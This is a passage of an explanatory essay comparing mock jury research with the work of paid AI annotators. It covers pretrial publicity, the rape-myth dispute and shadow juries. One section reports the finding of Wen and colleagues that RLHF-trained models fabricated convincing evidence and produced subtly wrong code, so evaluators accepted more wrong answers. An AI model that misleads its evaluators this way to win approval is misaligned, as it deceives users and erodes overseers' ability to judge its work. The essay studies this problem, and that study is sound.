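*Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* reports that a meta-analysis by Nietzel and colleagues found no difference in the impact of expert evidence between jurors who deliberated and those who did not. This is mildly reassuring about studies of individual verdicts. However, the meta-analysis did not compare mock jurors with sworn ones, and none of its studies examined deliberation after expert testimony in a child sexual abuse case, the type of case used in several important experiments on experts.

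Research on pretrial publicity (news coverage of a case before the trial) is better suited to studying how realism changes an effect. People read about real cases on their own, so psychologists can study the influence of publicity both inside and outside the laboratory. Like some expert testimony, publicity can give jurors information that affects how they see everything else in the case.

In a 1999 meta-analysis cited by The Jury Expert (2014), Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that negative publicity generally makes jurors more likely to judge a defendant guilty. The effects were larger in studies that used real publicity or people from the jury pool, and smaller in studies of students. If this pattern is right, simulations with students underestimated the effect of publicity.

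A later meta-analysis, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, covered 98 effects. Publicity against the defendant increased perceptions of guilt, and publicity in the defendant's favour reduced them. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, what the control group had read, whether the case was real, and whether the researchers analyzed individual jurors or whole juries. Two of these, the reality of the case and the unit of analysis, are also among the main ways a typical experiment on experts differs from a trial.

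Courts often assume that deliberation reduces bias from publicity. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarizes a study by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy (2020) of how publicity affected the verdicts and impressions of 495 mock jurors on 96 juries. The title of their paper begins "Your bias is rubbing off on me", which points to the opposite risk. Jurors may pass bias on to each other when they talk, and a study of individual verdicts would miss that effect.

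Court records on pretrial publicity differ from the experimental findings. Jon Bruschke, a communications researcher, argues in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* that people have massively overstated the influence of publicity. In his data on federal trials, defendants whose cases received heavy publicity were convicted at the same rate as those whose cases received none.

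The experiments and the court records could both be correct. Experiments estimate how publicity affects the people who read it, but conviction rates also depend on how the courtroom responds to it. When a case attracts hostile coverage, the defence can ask to move the trial or reject jurors who have followed the news. Publicity might therefore bias its readers without visibly changing conviction rates, because the lawyers have kept those readers off the jury. Heavily publicized cases may also involve stronger or weaker evidence than obscure ones, which would affect the verdicts too.

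If one side hires a distinguished professor, the other may hire one too, or question the professor at length about the fee. These responses could offset the effect of the professor's credentials, so a researcher who compared trials with and without distinguished experts might find identical conviction rates even if credentials strongly influenced each juror. A null result in court records would help show whether distinguished experts win cases, but it would be much weaker evidence about how an individual responds to credentials when nobody is arguing the other side.

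### What real jurors can show about experts

The Arizona Jury Project, a rare programme with access to live deliberations, recorded the discussions of 50 real civil juries. Such recordings can show which parts of an expert's testimony jurors bring up, what they misunderstand, and whether anyone corrects them. They capture real decisions and do not depend on jurors' memories.

Even a researcher with a perfect recording of deliberations could not determine how the jury would have decided if the expert had been less distinguished. A juror who praises a witness's qualifications may already have agreed with the witness and be looking for reasons to give the others. If a credential impressed everyone, nobody would need to mention it, so counting comments could miss the most influential cue.

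Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they assessed both the expert and the content of the testimony. Scott Sundby (1997) used interviews with jurors from capital trials in California and found that they often distrusted the professional experts called by the defence and saw them as hired guns.

Interviews depend on jurors' memory and candour, and jurors who have just decided a lawsuit have an obvious reason to say that the evidence mattered more than the expert's university. They may also be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. Interviews therefore probably understate the influence of peripheral cues, but it is impossible to tell by how much from the interviews alone. The small number of trials is a further limit, since the 55 jurors heard only the experts who testified in seven cases.

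In Sundby's interviews, jurors volunteered the same suspicion of experts that Cooper and Neuhaus had produced experimentally by raising an expert's fee. This agreement makes it unlikely that mock jurors report this hired-gun suspicion only because a short case draws their attention to the money, but it does not show how many verdicts the suspicion changes.

### A dispute over rape myths in England and Wales

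In research on sexual offence trials, surveys of real jurors have conflicted with mock jury experiments about rape myths. These are false or prejudicial beliefs about rape, such as the idea that a genuine victim will have visible injuries. Researchers have measured these beliefs in hundreds of mock jurors and found that those who hold them more strongly are less likely to convict. Cheryl Thomas, who leads the UCL Jury Project, thinks this research has misled people about real juries.

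*Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* describes how Thomas gave 771 discharged jurors statements about rape and asked whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure. She concluded in 2020 that hardly any jurors believed common myths about rape, and that earlier claims of widespread juror bias in sexual offence cases were not valid. Fiona Leverick's review of mock jury studies, published the same year, found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors do hold such beliefs. Leverick, James Chalmers and Vanessa Munro replied to Thomas in 2021, and a larger group led by Ellen Daly published another critical commentary in 2023.

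In *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, Hudspith, Wager and colleagues (2024) criticize Thomas's survey because it could not test whether jurors' beliefs were related to their verdicts, or whether jurors who held rape myths influenced the others. Thomas also used a few separate statements instead of a validated scale. A juror who rejects a myth in the abstract may still think, in an actual case, that the complainant should have fought back.

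Hudspith and colleagues also question whether "hardly any" is a fair summary. On one item, more than 35% of the jurors were unsure or thought that rapists were more likely to be strangers than acquaintances. But being unsure about a factual question is very different from refusing to convict, so this figure does not measure the share of biased jurors either.

Even a small share could matter. In England and Wales, as few as ten of the 12 jurors can be enough to convict, so three who refuse can prevent a conviction. Suppose some jurors believe a myth so firmly that they will always vote to acquit in a certain kind of case. With random selection, about 2% of juries would include three or more of them if they made up 5% of the population, 11% if they made up 10%, and 44% if they made up 20%. A survey of general attitudes cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it does not measure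 which beliefs jurors would still hold after hearing the evidence and discussing it.

Many mock jury studies leave out deliberation. Lewis Ross's *Mock Juries, Real Trials* examines the quantitative studies in Leverick's review. Of 29 studies on rape myths and blaming the victim, 28 found a statistically significant relationship, but none included deliberation or a realistic re-enactment. Of 28 studies on reluctance to convict, 25 suggested a relationship, and only two included deliberation. The agreement among these studies is impressive, but repeating the ones without deliberation would not show whether discussion removes the effect.

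More realistic studies partly fill the gap. Munro and her colleagues staged mock trials with about 75 minutes of live acting followed by deliberation, and heard jurors appeal to rape myths. Researchers on the Scottish Government's project also heard this, although in that study other jurors very often challenged the myths. This gives some support to Thomas's side, since it suggests that jurors can voice a prejudice during deliberation without it deciding the verdict.

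In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, belief in rape myths still predicted acquittal after deliberation. But the participants had answered advertisements in a small town and on a university campus, and their average age was 23. In 2026, *Intimate partner rape* again found that belief in rape myths predicted mock jurors' verdicts, and recommended that future studies record verdicts before and after deliberation.

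Thomas objects to any study that relies on volunteers. In her research, 87% of real jurors said they would rather not have been called for jury service, whereas mock jurors choose to take part. This difference is real, but its importance depends on whether volunteers are more influenced by rape myths than other people. Real jurors' reluctance to serve is not evidence that they are. The objection also applies to some extent to surveys, since reluctant jurors may answer them carelessly.

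Court statistics are inconclusive because conviction rates depend on which cases prosecutors bring. Thomas's analysis of jury verdicts found an average conviction rate of 50% over 15 years for recent rapes of adult women, with rates of 63%, 72% and 67% in the last three years, 2019 to 2021. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* cites prosecution figures of 58% for rape and 83% for offences in general. Only 2.7% of the rapes that police recorded in the year to September 2024 led to a charge within that year. Most complaints therefore never reach a jury, and the evidence in those that do may be weaker or stronger than in cases involving other crimes.

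Hudspith and colleagues describe a study of 394 stranger rape cases in which those said to have happened outdoors were 50% more likely to end in conviction. The researchers suggest that jurors may be applying the myth that "real rape" happens outside. Outdoor cases could also have more witnesses or camera footage, in which case jurors would be right to convict more often. Field data come from real verdicts, but they usually present this difficulty because the cases also differ in other ways.

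Thomas and her critics are also answering somewhat different questions. She asked how many jurors hold certain beliefs, while most of the mock jury studies tested whether people with those beliefs judge a case differently. A myth could strongly affect the jurors who believe it even if few do. A 2021 review of sexual offence cases for the Scottish courts, chaired by Lady Dorrian, likewise found that the results conflict less than people often report. Thomas and her critics do disagree about whether rape myths change many verdicts, but neither her survey nor the studies without deliberation tested that.

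### Policy without an agreed answer

Governments have had to act on this evidence anyway. The Scottish Government relied on Leverick's review and its own mock jury project when it proposed a pilot of rape trials without juries, though it halted the plan at the last minute. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, was more cautious. In its 2023 consultation on evidence in sexual offence prosecutions, it observed that "we know very little from real jurors" about how they weigh evidence and deliberate, and suggested there might be a case for more research with jurors, including on their deliberations.

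The dispute also affects the use of experts. In 2006, the UK government consulted on letting prosecutors call experts to explain how people commonly react to rape. It did not go ahead, partly because of the risk of an expensive "battle of experts". Such testimony would be much less useful if Thomas is right that few jurors hold false beliefs about rape.

Hudspith and colleagues reviewed eight studies of attempts to correct rape myths, including expert testimony and instructions from the judge, and found mixed results. In one study, mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when experts connected the research to a hypothetical scenario than when they only summarized the research. Similarly, Kovera and colleagues found that a concrete example made expert testimony more useful to mock jurors. But all eight studies used mock jurors, so a critic who doubts that rape myths influence real juries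 will also doubt that these remedies would help.

### Mock juries at real trials

In *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, Ross proposes reviving shadow juries, which watch a real trial alongside the real jury and then deliberate separately. Researchers would record the deliberations and would not need scripts or actors. Participants would judge events that may actually have happened to people they could see.

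The proposal also partly addresses Thomas's objection about volunteers. Courts summon more people than they need, and researchers could recruit the shadow jurors from those the court had dismissed, as in the studies in Illinois (by Diamond and Zeisel) and Korea. People could still refuse, but those who agreed would at least have come to court because they had to.

The term "shadow jury" sometimes covers less demanding methods. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* used a real trial to test whether publicity effects found in laboratories also occur in more natural settings. Its participants included 115 people eligible for jury service. But the researchers reconstructed the trial from notes, and participants read the material online. Ross does not count this as a true shadow jury, because the participants neither saw a witness nor sat in a courtroom.

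Shadow juries, unlike interviews and court records, would allow some random assignment. Ross suggests that researchers could vary the composition of the panels, give only some of them information about rape myths, or have some leave the courtroom during a judge's instruction or a cross-examination. The last idea could be adapted to experts by having two panels watch the same civil trial and one of them, chosen at random, leave while the lawyers discuss an expert's qualifications or fee. Because these jurors might guess that they had missed something important, the other panel should leave for an equally long but less important part of the trial.

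With two shadow juries at each trial, researchers could also measure how often juries hearing the same case disagree. In the Oxford study of 30 trials, the shadow and real juries disagreed in a quarter of cases. Two real juries might disagree just as often, so this result alone doesn't show that people decide differently when a verdict counts. If two shadow juries also disagreed with each other in a quarter of cases, researchers would not need the lack of consequences to explain the Oxford result.

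Ross argues that publicizing these disagreements need not weaken confidence in the courts. He says that earlier research showing that judges and juries disagree caused no crisis, and that confidence should not depend on ignorance of how the system works. He also doubts that a shadow jury's acquittal would be enough to overturn a conviction in England and Wales, where courts already accept majority verdicts over the objections of one or two jurors. If a disagreement did reveal a wrongful conviction, he thinks that would count in favour of the research.

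Sexual offence trials raise a more practical problem, because a complainant may not want 12 more strangers in the room. Ross would accept giving complainants an effective veto, and expects enough of them to agree, particularly those who testify by video. The trials in the study would then not be a random sample, which would matter if complainants who agreed were, for example, more confident witnesses.

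Ross accepts that shadow jurors would still know their verdict had no effect, but sees this as a reason to combine methods rather than reject the proposal.

Statistical power would be low even across many trials. Suppose two panels disagree in a quarter of trials, as the Oxford juries did, and researchers want to know whether hearing an expert's credentials makes a panel more likely to side with that expert. Only the trials in which the panels disagree help to answer this. A study of 30 trials would include seven or eight of these, and the result would be statistically significant only if all of them went in the same direction. Researchers would need about 190 trials and more than 4,000 shadow jurors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point increase in verdicts for the expert's side.

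A smaller study could still test whether the arguments mock jurors make about experts also come up after a real trial. Researchers could also ask each shadow juror for a private verdict before deliberation, which would show whether discussion usually moved people towards the expert with better credentials or the one with better evidence.

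## How the work of paid annotators compares with that of mock jurors

Like the participants in many mock jury experiments, paid annotators usually read text on a screen and judge it alone, often within minutes. Their work varies a great deal between projects, so the resemblance is closer in some than in others.

### Who annotates, and for how much

The cheapest annotation is paid by the piece. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent for each comparison of two answers. At that rate, a worker would have to judge a pair every five seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

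Many other annotators work for outsourcing firms or online platforms. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for it. The two groups found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The respondents also included content moderators and people who rate search results. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one American on the platform Outlier said the real rate there was below $5 an hour, counting unpaid work.

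Specialists earn far more. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and offered up to $250 an hour to dermatologists and $150 to poets. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites an advertised rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. These rates are at the top of the range. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that relies largely on Mercor's own figures, puts average pay at $111 an hour on Mercor and $31 among AI trainers generally.

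Nobody has a reliable count of paid annotators. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) gives an estimate of nearly 200,000 people with "earning opportunities" and another 9,000 full-time jobs, but the estimate was commissioned by Scale AI, which sells annotation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

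Gittings and colleagues recruited their first mock jurors on Mechanical Turk, the same marketplace as the one-cent comparisons, so their participants may be much like the crowd workers who rate answers. They are less like a dermatologist rating answers about skin disease, who can often check the substance. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts instead write medical cases, legal questions and maths problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct the model's answer. Someone who wrote the problem usually knows the solution already, so a confident wrong answer is unlikely to persuade them.

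### From two answers to one label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a public set of ratings. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and the finished set contains 40,476 pairs of replies. Annotators read a conversation and two possible replies, which averaged a little under 300 words each. They chose one of six options, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither as valid. They also justified their choice in 10 to 50 words.

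The two vendors that supplied the annotators required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for work in other languages. The project encouraged annotators to check claims on the web but banned them from using language models.

Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They discarded the pair if even those three scores disagreed widely, or if any annotator had marked neither reply as valid.

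This procedure removes dissent that a jury would have to deal with. Suppose five annotators give a pair scores of 2, 2, 2, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second reply. The three 2s match exactly, so the label is 2. If those three people liked the second reply's confident tone and the other two had found a factual error in it, the label would not reflect the error. Averaging all five scores would have given 0.6, or 1 after rounding. On a jury, the two dissenters could have tried to explain the error to the others.

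Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 between annotators, where 1 means perfect agreement. They attribute this very high agreement partly to recruitment and quality control, but also to removing outlying scores and pairs with large disagreements, which would raise agreement even if nobody judged any better. Annotators can also agree because the same cue impressed them all. Pooling their votes can then increase a shared bias, as majority voting can on a jury.

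Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI selected annotators for agreement when training GPT-3, with an agreement rate of 76%. Anthropic selected people who wrote well and observed a rate of 63%. These figures are older, and neither measures how often the annotators were right.

The instructions also affect what counts as a bias. For its project, NVIDIA asked people who rated code to consider whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed established styles. Workers on the one-cent project were asked to give equal weight to helpfulness and verbosity. An annotator who prefers a longer answer under those instructions is doing the job correctly. Jurors are not told to favour the expert who talks longest, so the same preference would be much more worrying in court.

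### Speed, training and checks

Most mock jurors can take as long as they like with a written case, but many annotators are timed. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One worker at the outsourcing firm Telus described having five minutes to review a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time.

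Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, while 36% called it ineffective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity emphasize that 87% "regularly" receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure includes people who have this problem only about once a month. For 46%, it happened at least several times a week.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialized answers if they lacked the expertise to rate them, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under the two-route theory, raters who cannot follow the rest of an answer may then rely on cues such as a confident tone.

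Employers check annotators' work in ways that no court checks a juror's. One survey respondent said Telus scored its raters weekly on quality-control tasks. Mercor's contractors install time-tracking software, partly because some have used AI to critique the AI. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and only 14% thought the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear.

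It is hard to say whether these checks reduce reliance on cues, because accountability can encourage either careful thought or conformity. An annotator facing an unclear standard might examine each answer closely, or might guess which answer a checker would prefer. A tight time limit makes guessing more tempting.

### The three groups compared

The table describes the usual conditions, and there are exceptions in every column.

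| | Mock jurors | Real jurors | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Students, online volunteers or local adults | People whom a court has summoned | Crowd workers, contractors and specialists |
| Medium | Mostly text, sometimes video | Live witnesses and exhibits | Mostly text on a screen, sometimes code, images or video |
| Length | Minutes to a few hours | Often days | Often minutes per item, sometimes much longer |
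| Discussion | Usually none | Required before a verdict | Usually none before rating |
| Consequences | None for the parties | Prison, damages or release | May affect a model's behaviour, but each rating has little influence |
| Accountability | Little | An oath, other jurors, and the parties in open court | Quality scores, rejected work and suspension |
| Repetition | One case | Usually one case | Many items, sometimes for months |
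| Feedback | None | Rarely any on whether the verdict was right | Some, often without an explanation |
| Opposing argument | Sometimes a second expert or cross-examination | Cross-examination, and often an opposing expert | Usually none, though a second answer may disagree |

In the typical online mock jury experiment, participants are paid to read text alone, without discussion. These conditions make the experiment less informative about real juries but more informative about annotators, who work in much the same way. Two of Diamond's six threats to jury simulations largely disappear when the results are applied to annotators, because annotators don't attend a trial and seldom deliberate.

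Diamond's objection to the choice of outcome also applies differently to annotators, because jury researchers use ratings as a substitute for verdicts, while developers want the ratings themselves. A court might ignore the effect of the DNA expert's doctorate because it was small and appeared only in ratings. A developer who trains a model on ratings would want to know about even a small effect, because training can exploit it thousands of times.

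But annotators also have experience that mock jurors lack. One journalist told Mint that he spent 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles. Someone who does this for months may learn where models tend to make mistakes, or which shortcuts get through quality control. Neither can happen in an experiment with one case per person. Not every annotator gets so much practice, though. If each pair received three to five ratings, the published NVIDIA data contain an average of only about 20 to 30 ratings per annotator.

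Annotators often see two answers side by side, the condition in which irrelevant neuroscience impressed people most. Studies that show each person only one version of an expert or explanation may therefore underestimate the effect of such cues on annotators. The closest courtroom equivalent is a trial with opposing experts, but those experts can answer each other's claims, while two AI answers normally don't respond to each other.

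The most important difference may be that a developer can use many thousands of annotators' ratings to adjust a model towards whatever the annotators approve of. An expert witness has practised on a few juries at most, and seldom learns exactly what persuaded them. If annotators slightly prefer invented statistics to honest uncertainty, training can make invented statistics more common, even if nobody intended it. Mock jury experiments cannot show this effect because they hold the expert's testimony fixed.

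### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically collect human ratings, train a "reward model" to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem.

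Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice. They earned more for correct judgments, such as $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

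Training made the models' outputs hardly any more correct, but evaluators approved of them more often.

| | Reading, trained on evaluations of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

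The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain it. Lack of effort does not explain it well either, since readers used their full three minutes with both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

Training caused the change, but the experiment did not isolate which features of the text persuaded evaluators. Wen and colleagues looked for these features in the outputs and the evaluators' comments. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and made subtler reasoning errors. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only about 27% of the full set.

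Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Performance improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the other rewards. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding what looks right to people, rather than from training in general.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the reading result. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward approximated their evaluators' judgments well, correlating with them at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. But there were only ten evaluators, and the average increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = .049).

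The three-minute time limit probably mattered too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, so reading one in full would have required about five times a normal reading speed. Evaluators had a financial incentive to answer correctly but too little time to check the answer properly, much like a motivated juror who cannot follow technical testimony. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the payment, however, so we cannot tell from their results how much a longer limit or a larger bonus would have helped.

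Wen and colleagues also removed ten of the 45 readers they first hired, mainly for low accuracy and for agreeing blindly with the model. Less selective projects might see more errors. But the models were small, at about seven billion parameters each, and date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, although the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Their study provides good evidence that training on approval can make wrong answers more persuasive, but its percentages are not estimates for current models.

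### Citations, length and polish

Later studies have examined particular features of answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 votes from a public website where users asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and chose the better one. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. If two answers were otherwise equal, one that was a unit higher on the researchers' standardized scale for length had about a 58% chance of winning, rather than 50%. For citations, the chance was about 55%.

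Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim beside them were associated with winning (coefficient 0.285), and so were irrelevant citations (0.273). An irrelevant citation is a good example of a peripheral cue because it adds the appearance of authority but no evidence.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. A model that cites more pages may also search better or explain more, and users may have voted for those qualities. In addition, the voters were members of the public who wanted answers to their own questions, not paid annotators with instructions.

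Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among experts. In 12,249 comparisons, 102 researchers chose between answers to scientific questions. When the difference in the number of citations grew by one standard deviation, the answer with more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. A similar increase in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect. In another 169 comparisons, annotators who had PhDs or were in PhD programmes also tended to favour answers with fewer citations and more diverse sources, and they penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

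The two-route theory would predict this contrast between the two studies. Researchers can judge the science, so they have less need to treat a row of citations as a sign of quality. They may also find superfluous references irritating. Similarly, McCabe and colleagues found that a clinician's opinion persuaded students less than it persuaded representative mock jurors.

No single study compared experts and members of the public on the same answers. The two studies used different questions, and Hou and colleagues also adjusted for how much unique content each answer had. Neither study randomly added or removed citations. Expertise is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the conflict.

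In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. They tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, although some raters clearly favoured the originals. Clarity also improved people's opinion of the DNA expert, but neither result shows that the clearer version made anyone more likely to accept a false claim.

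In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants from the recruitment site Prolific read pairs of texts that made the same scientific claim, one by a human and one by a language model, and rated which expressed it more confidently. Each person judged 20 pairs, and the researchers excluded nine people for reasons such as failing an attention check or spending too long away from the screen. The task measures whether people notice a difference in confidence, but not whether they believe the more confident text. A jury researcher would call it a manipulation check. To test persuasion, researchers would have to show raters similar pairs and ask which text was more accurate.

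*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) comes closer to such a test. Prolific participants with at least an undergraduate degree rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, and rationales written by a language model shifted their ratings. The researchers also checked whether the length of a rationale predicted the change in rating. The coefficients for length were slightly negative for both right and wrong answers, so there was no sign that longer rationales made answers seem more plausible. However, ratings could go up or down, so the coefficients don't show that longer rationales were less persuasive either.

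### Which courtroom findings have a counterpart

The importance of a satisfying explanation is the mock jury finding with the clearest counterpart in the work of paid annotators. In the DNA experiments, satisfaction with the explanation was only correlated with guilty votes. Wen and colleagues changed the arguments by training the model that wrote them, and evaluators then accepted more wrong answers. Coherence and convincing evidence probably contributed, though the experiment didn't test them separately.

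A training course for annotators could have the same fault as expert testimony about confessions. It could teach annotators to reject more answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Tests of such a course should therefore count both the correct answers that annotators reject and the wrong ones they accept.

An expert witness's credentials have only a loose counterpart in the answers that annotators rate. Citations can lend authority to a claim, but unlike a doctorate, they also give the reader a way to check it. None of the rater studies described here showed people the same answer with and without a claim such as "as a cardiologist". Nor did any study vary both a sign of authority and the difficulty of the answer independently, so the main result of the PCB trial, that credentials help most when testimony is complex, remains untested on these raters.

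The tone of a written answer is partly comparable to a witness's manner. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Plain text has no equivalent of the speaker's voice, face or gender. The hired-gun effect also has no equivalent, since an AI answer comes without a fee or a record of testifying for one side.

Findings about jury deliberation have little bearing on annotators who rate independently. If developers gave annotators a critique of each answer, it might play the role that cross-examination plays in a trial. Researchers have tried using language models to write critiques or to debate each other in front of a human judge, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of them have not tested whether this helps people catch subtle, misleading errors.

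The effects of working conditions on raters are also largely unknown. None of the rater studies randomly varied the time limit, the payment or the opportunity to discuss an answer, and the evidence on expertise comes from comparing separate studies. Randomized experiments would be much easier to run on annotators than on jurors. For example, a developer can add an irrelevant citation to one of two otherwise identical answers and include the pair in an ordinary day's work.

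If the citation raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%, the developer would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is about 2% of the number of pairs in NVIDIA's published set. The developer would need more comparisons if each annotator judged several of the pairs, and far more to test whether the effect changed with time pressure or expertise. But the participants would be real annotators doing their normal job.

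## How much weight a courtroom finding should get for annotators

A developer may have to write instructions for annotators before running any experiments on them. The developer could rely on mock jury findings about what persuades people who cannot check an expert's claims, ignore them, or treat them as a list of things to test. The jury researchers described so far were arguing only about juries, so the three positions below are arguments someone could make, not views those researchers hold.

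### Three positions

The best argument for giving courtroom findings much weight is that they come from randomized experiments on people fairly similar to annotators. Such findings can be more useful than a confounded result from the population of interest, such as the link between citations and votes for AI answers. The two-route theory also concerns persuasion in general, not just in courts.

One argument for giving the findings little weight is that an annotator's task differs from a juror's. An annotator grades the text itself, often beside a rival answer, and does so hundreds of times. Some of the findings, such as the effect of an expert's closeness to the evidence, are also unreliable even in courtroom studies.

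The age of the courtroom findings is a further problem. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that when the things social scientists study change quickly, the decay of knowledge can become a large source of error. AI answers change faster than most of those things. People's reactions to a videotaped professor in 1996 may be a poor guide to reactions to this year's models. An experiment on annotators is also cheap to run, so there is less reason to borrow an estimate from elsewhere.

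The third position is to use courtroom findings only as hypotheses. If the developer tests a cue that turns out not to matter, they have wasted one small experiment. This is sensible, but it mostly postpones deciding how much weight the findings should get. Testing one cue before another already gives the courtroom finding some weight. If a small experiment on annotators then produces an imprecise estimate, the developer also has to decide whether to adjust it in light of the courtroom result.

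Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers writing about generalization mostly list threats to validity and rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The same complaint applies to the three positions here, which all depend on how alike mock jurors and annotators are, and in what respects.

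### Adjusting for a different mix of readers

Sometimes a finding differs between two populations only because they contain different proportions of the same kinds of people. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researcher can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

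P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

For annotators, the symbols would have these meanings:

- y is the outcome, such as a reader accepting an answer.
- x is the version of the cue, for example an answer with or without an impressive credential. Writing do(x) means that a researcher set the version, as in a randomized experiment.
- z is a characteristic that changes how people respond, such as how much effort they make.
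- P is a probability among the people studied, here the mock jurors, and P\* is a probability among the people of interest, the annotators.
- The vertical bar means "given", and Σ_z means adding up the results for every value of z.

To predict the cue's effect on annotators, the researcher multiplies the acceptance rate among mock jurors at each level of effort by the share of annotators at that level, then adds the products. The researcher does this once with the cue and once without it, and subtracts the second total from the first.

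In an invented example, half of readers accept the answer without the cue, regardless of effort. With the cue, acceptance rises by 20 points among low-effort readers, to 70%, and by 5 points among high-effort readers, to 55%.

| Share of low-effort readers | Acceptance without the cue | Acceptance with the cue | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
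| 20% | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

If the mock jury sample was evenly divided, its published result would be 12.5 points. That figure would be too low for a project in which 80% of annotators make little effort, and too high for one in which only 20% do.

Some evidence suggests that people do differ in this way. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which a source's credibility affected only people low in need for cognition, while the validity of an expert's scientific procedures affected only mock jurors high in it. A developer could measure annotators' need for cognition with an 18-question survey.

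The calculation assumes that a low-effort annotator responds to the cue the same way a low-effort mock juror does. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible with a causal diagram that marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If a sceptic marks all of them, nothing carries over and the experiment has to be redone with annotators. A sceptic therefore has to say which mechanisms differ, while anyone applying the result to annotators has to defend each one left unmarked.

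### Where the adjustment fails

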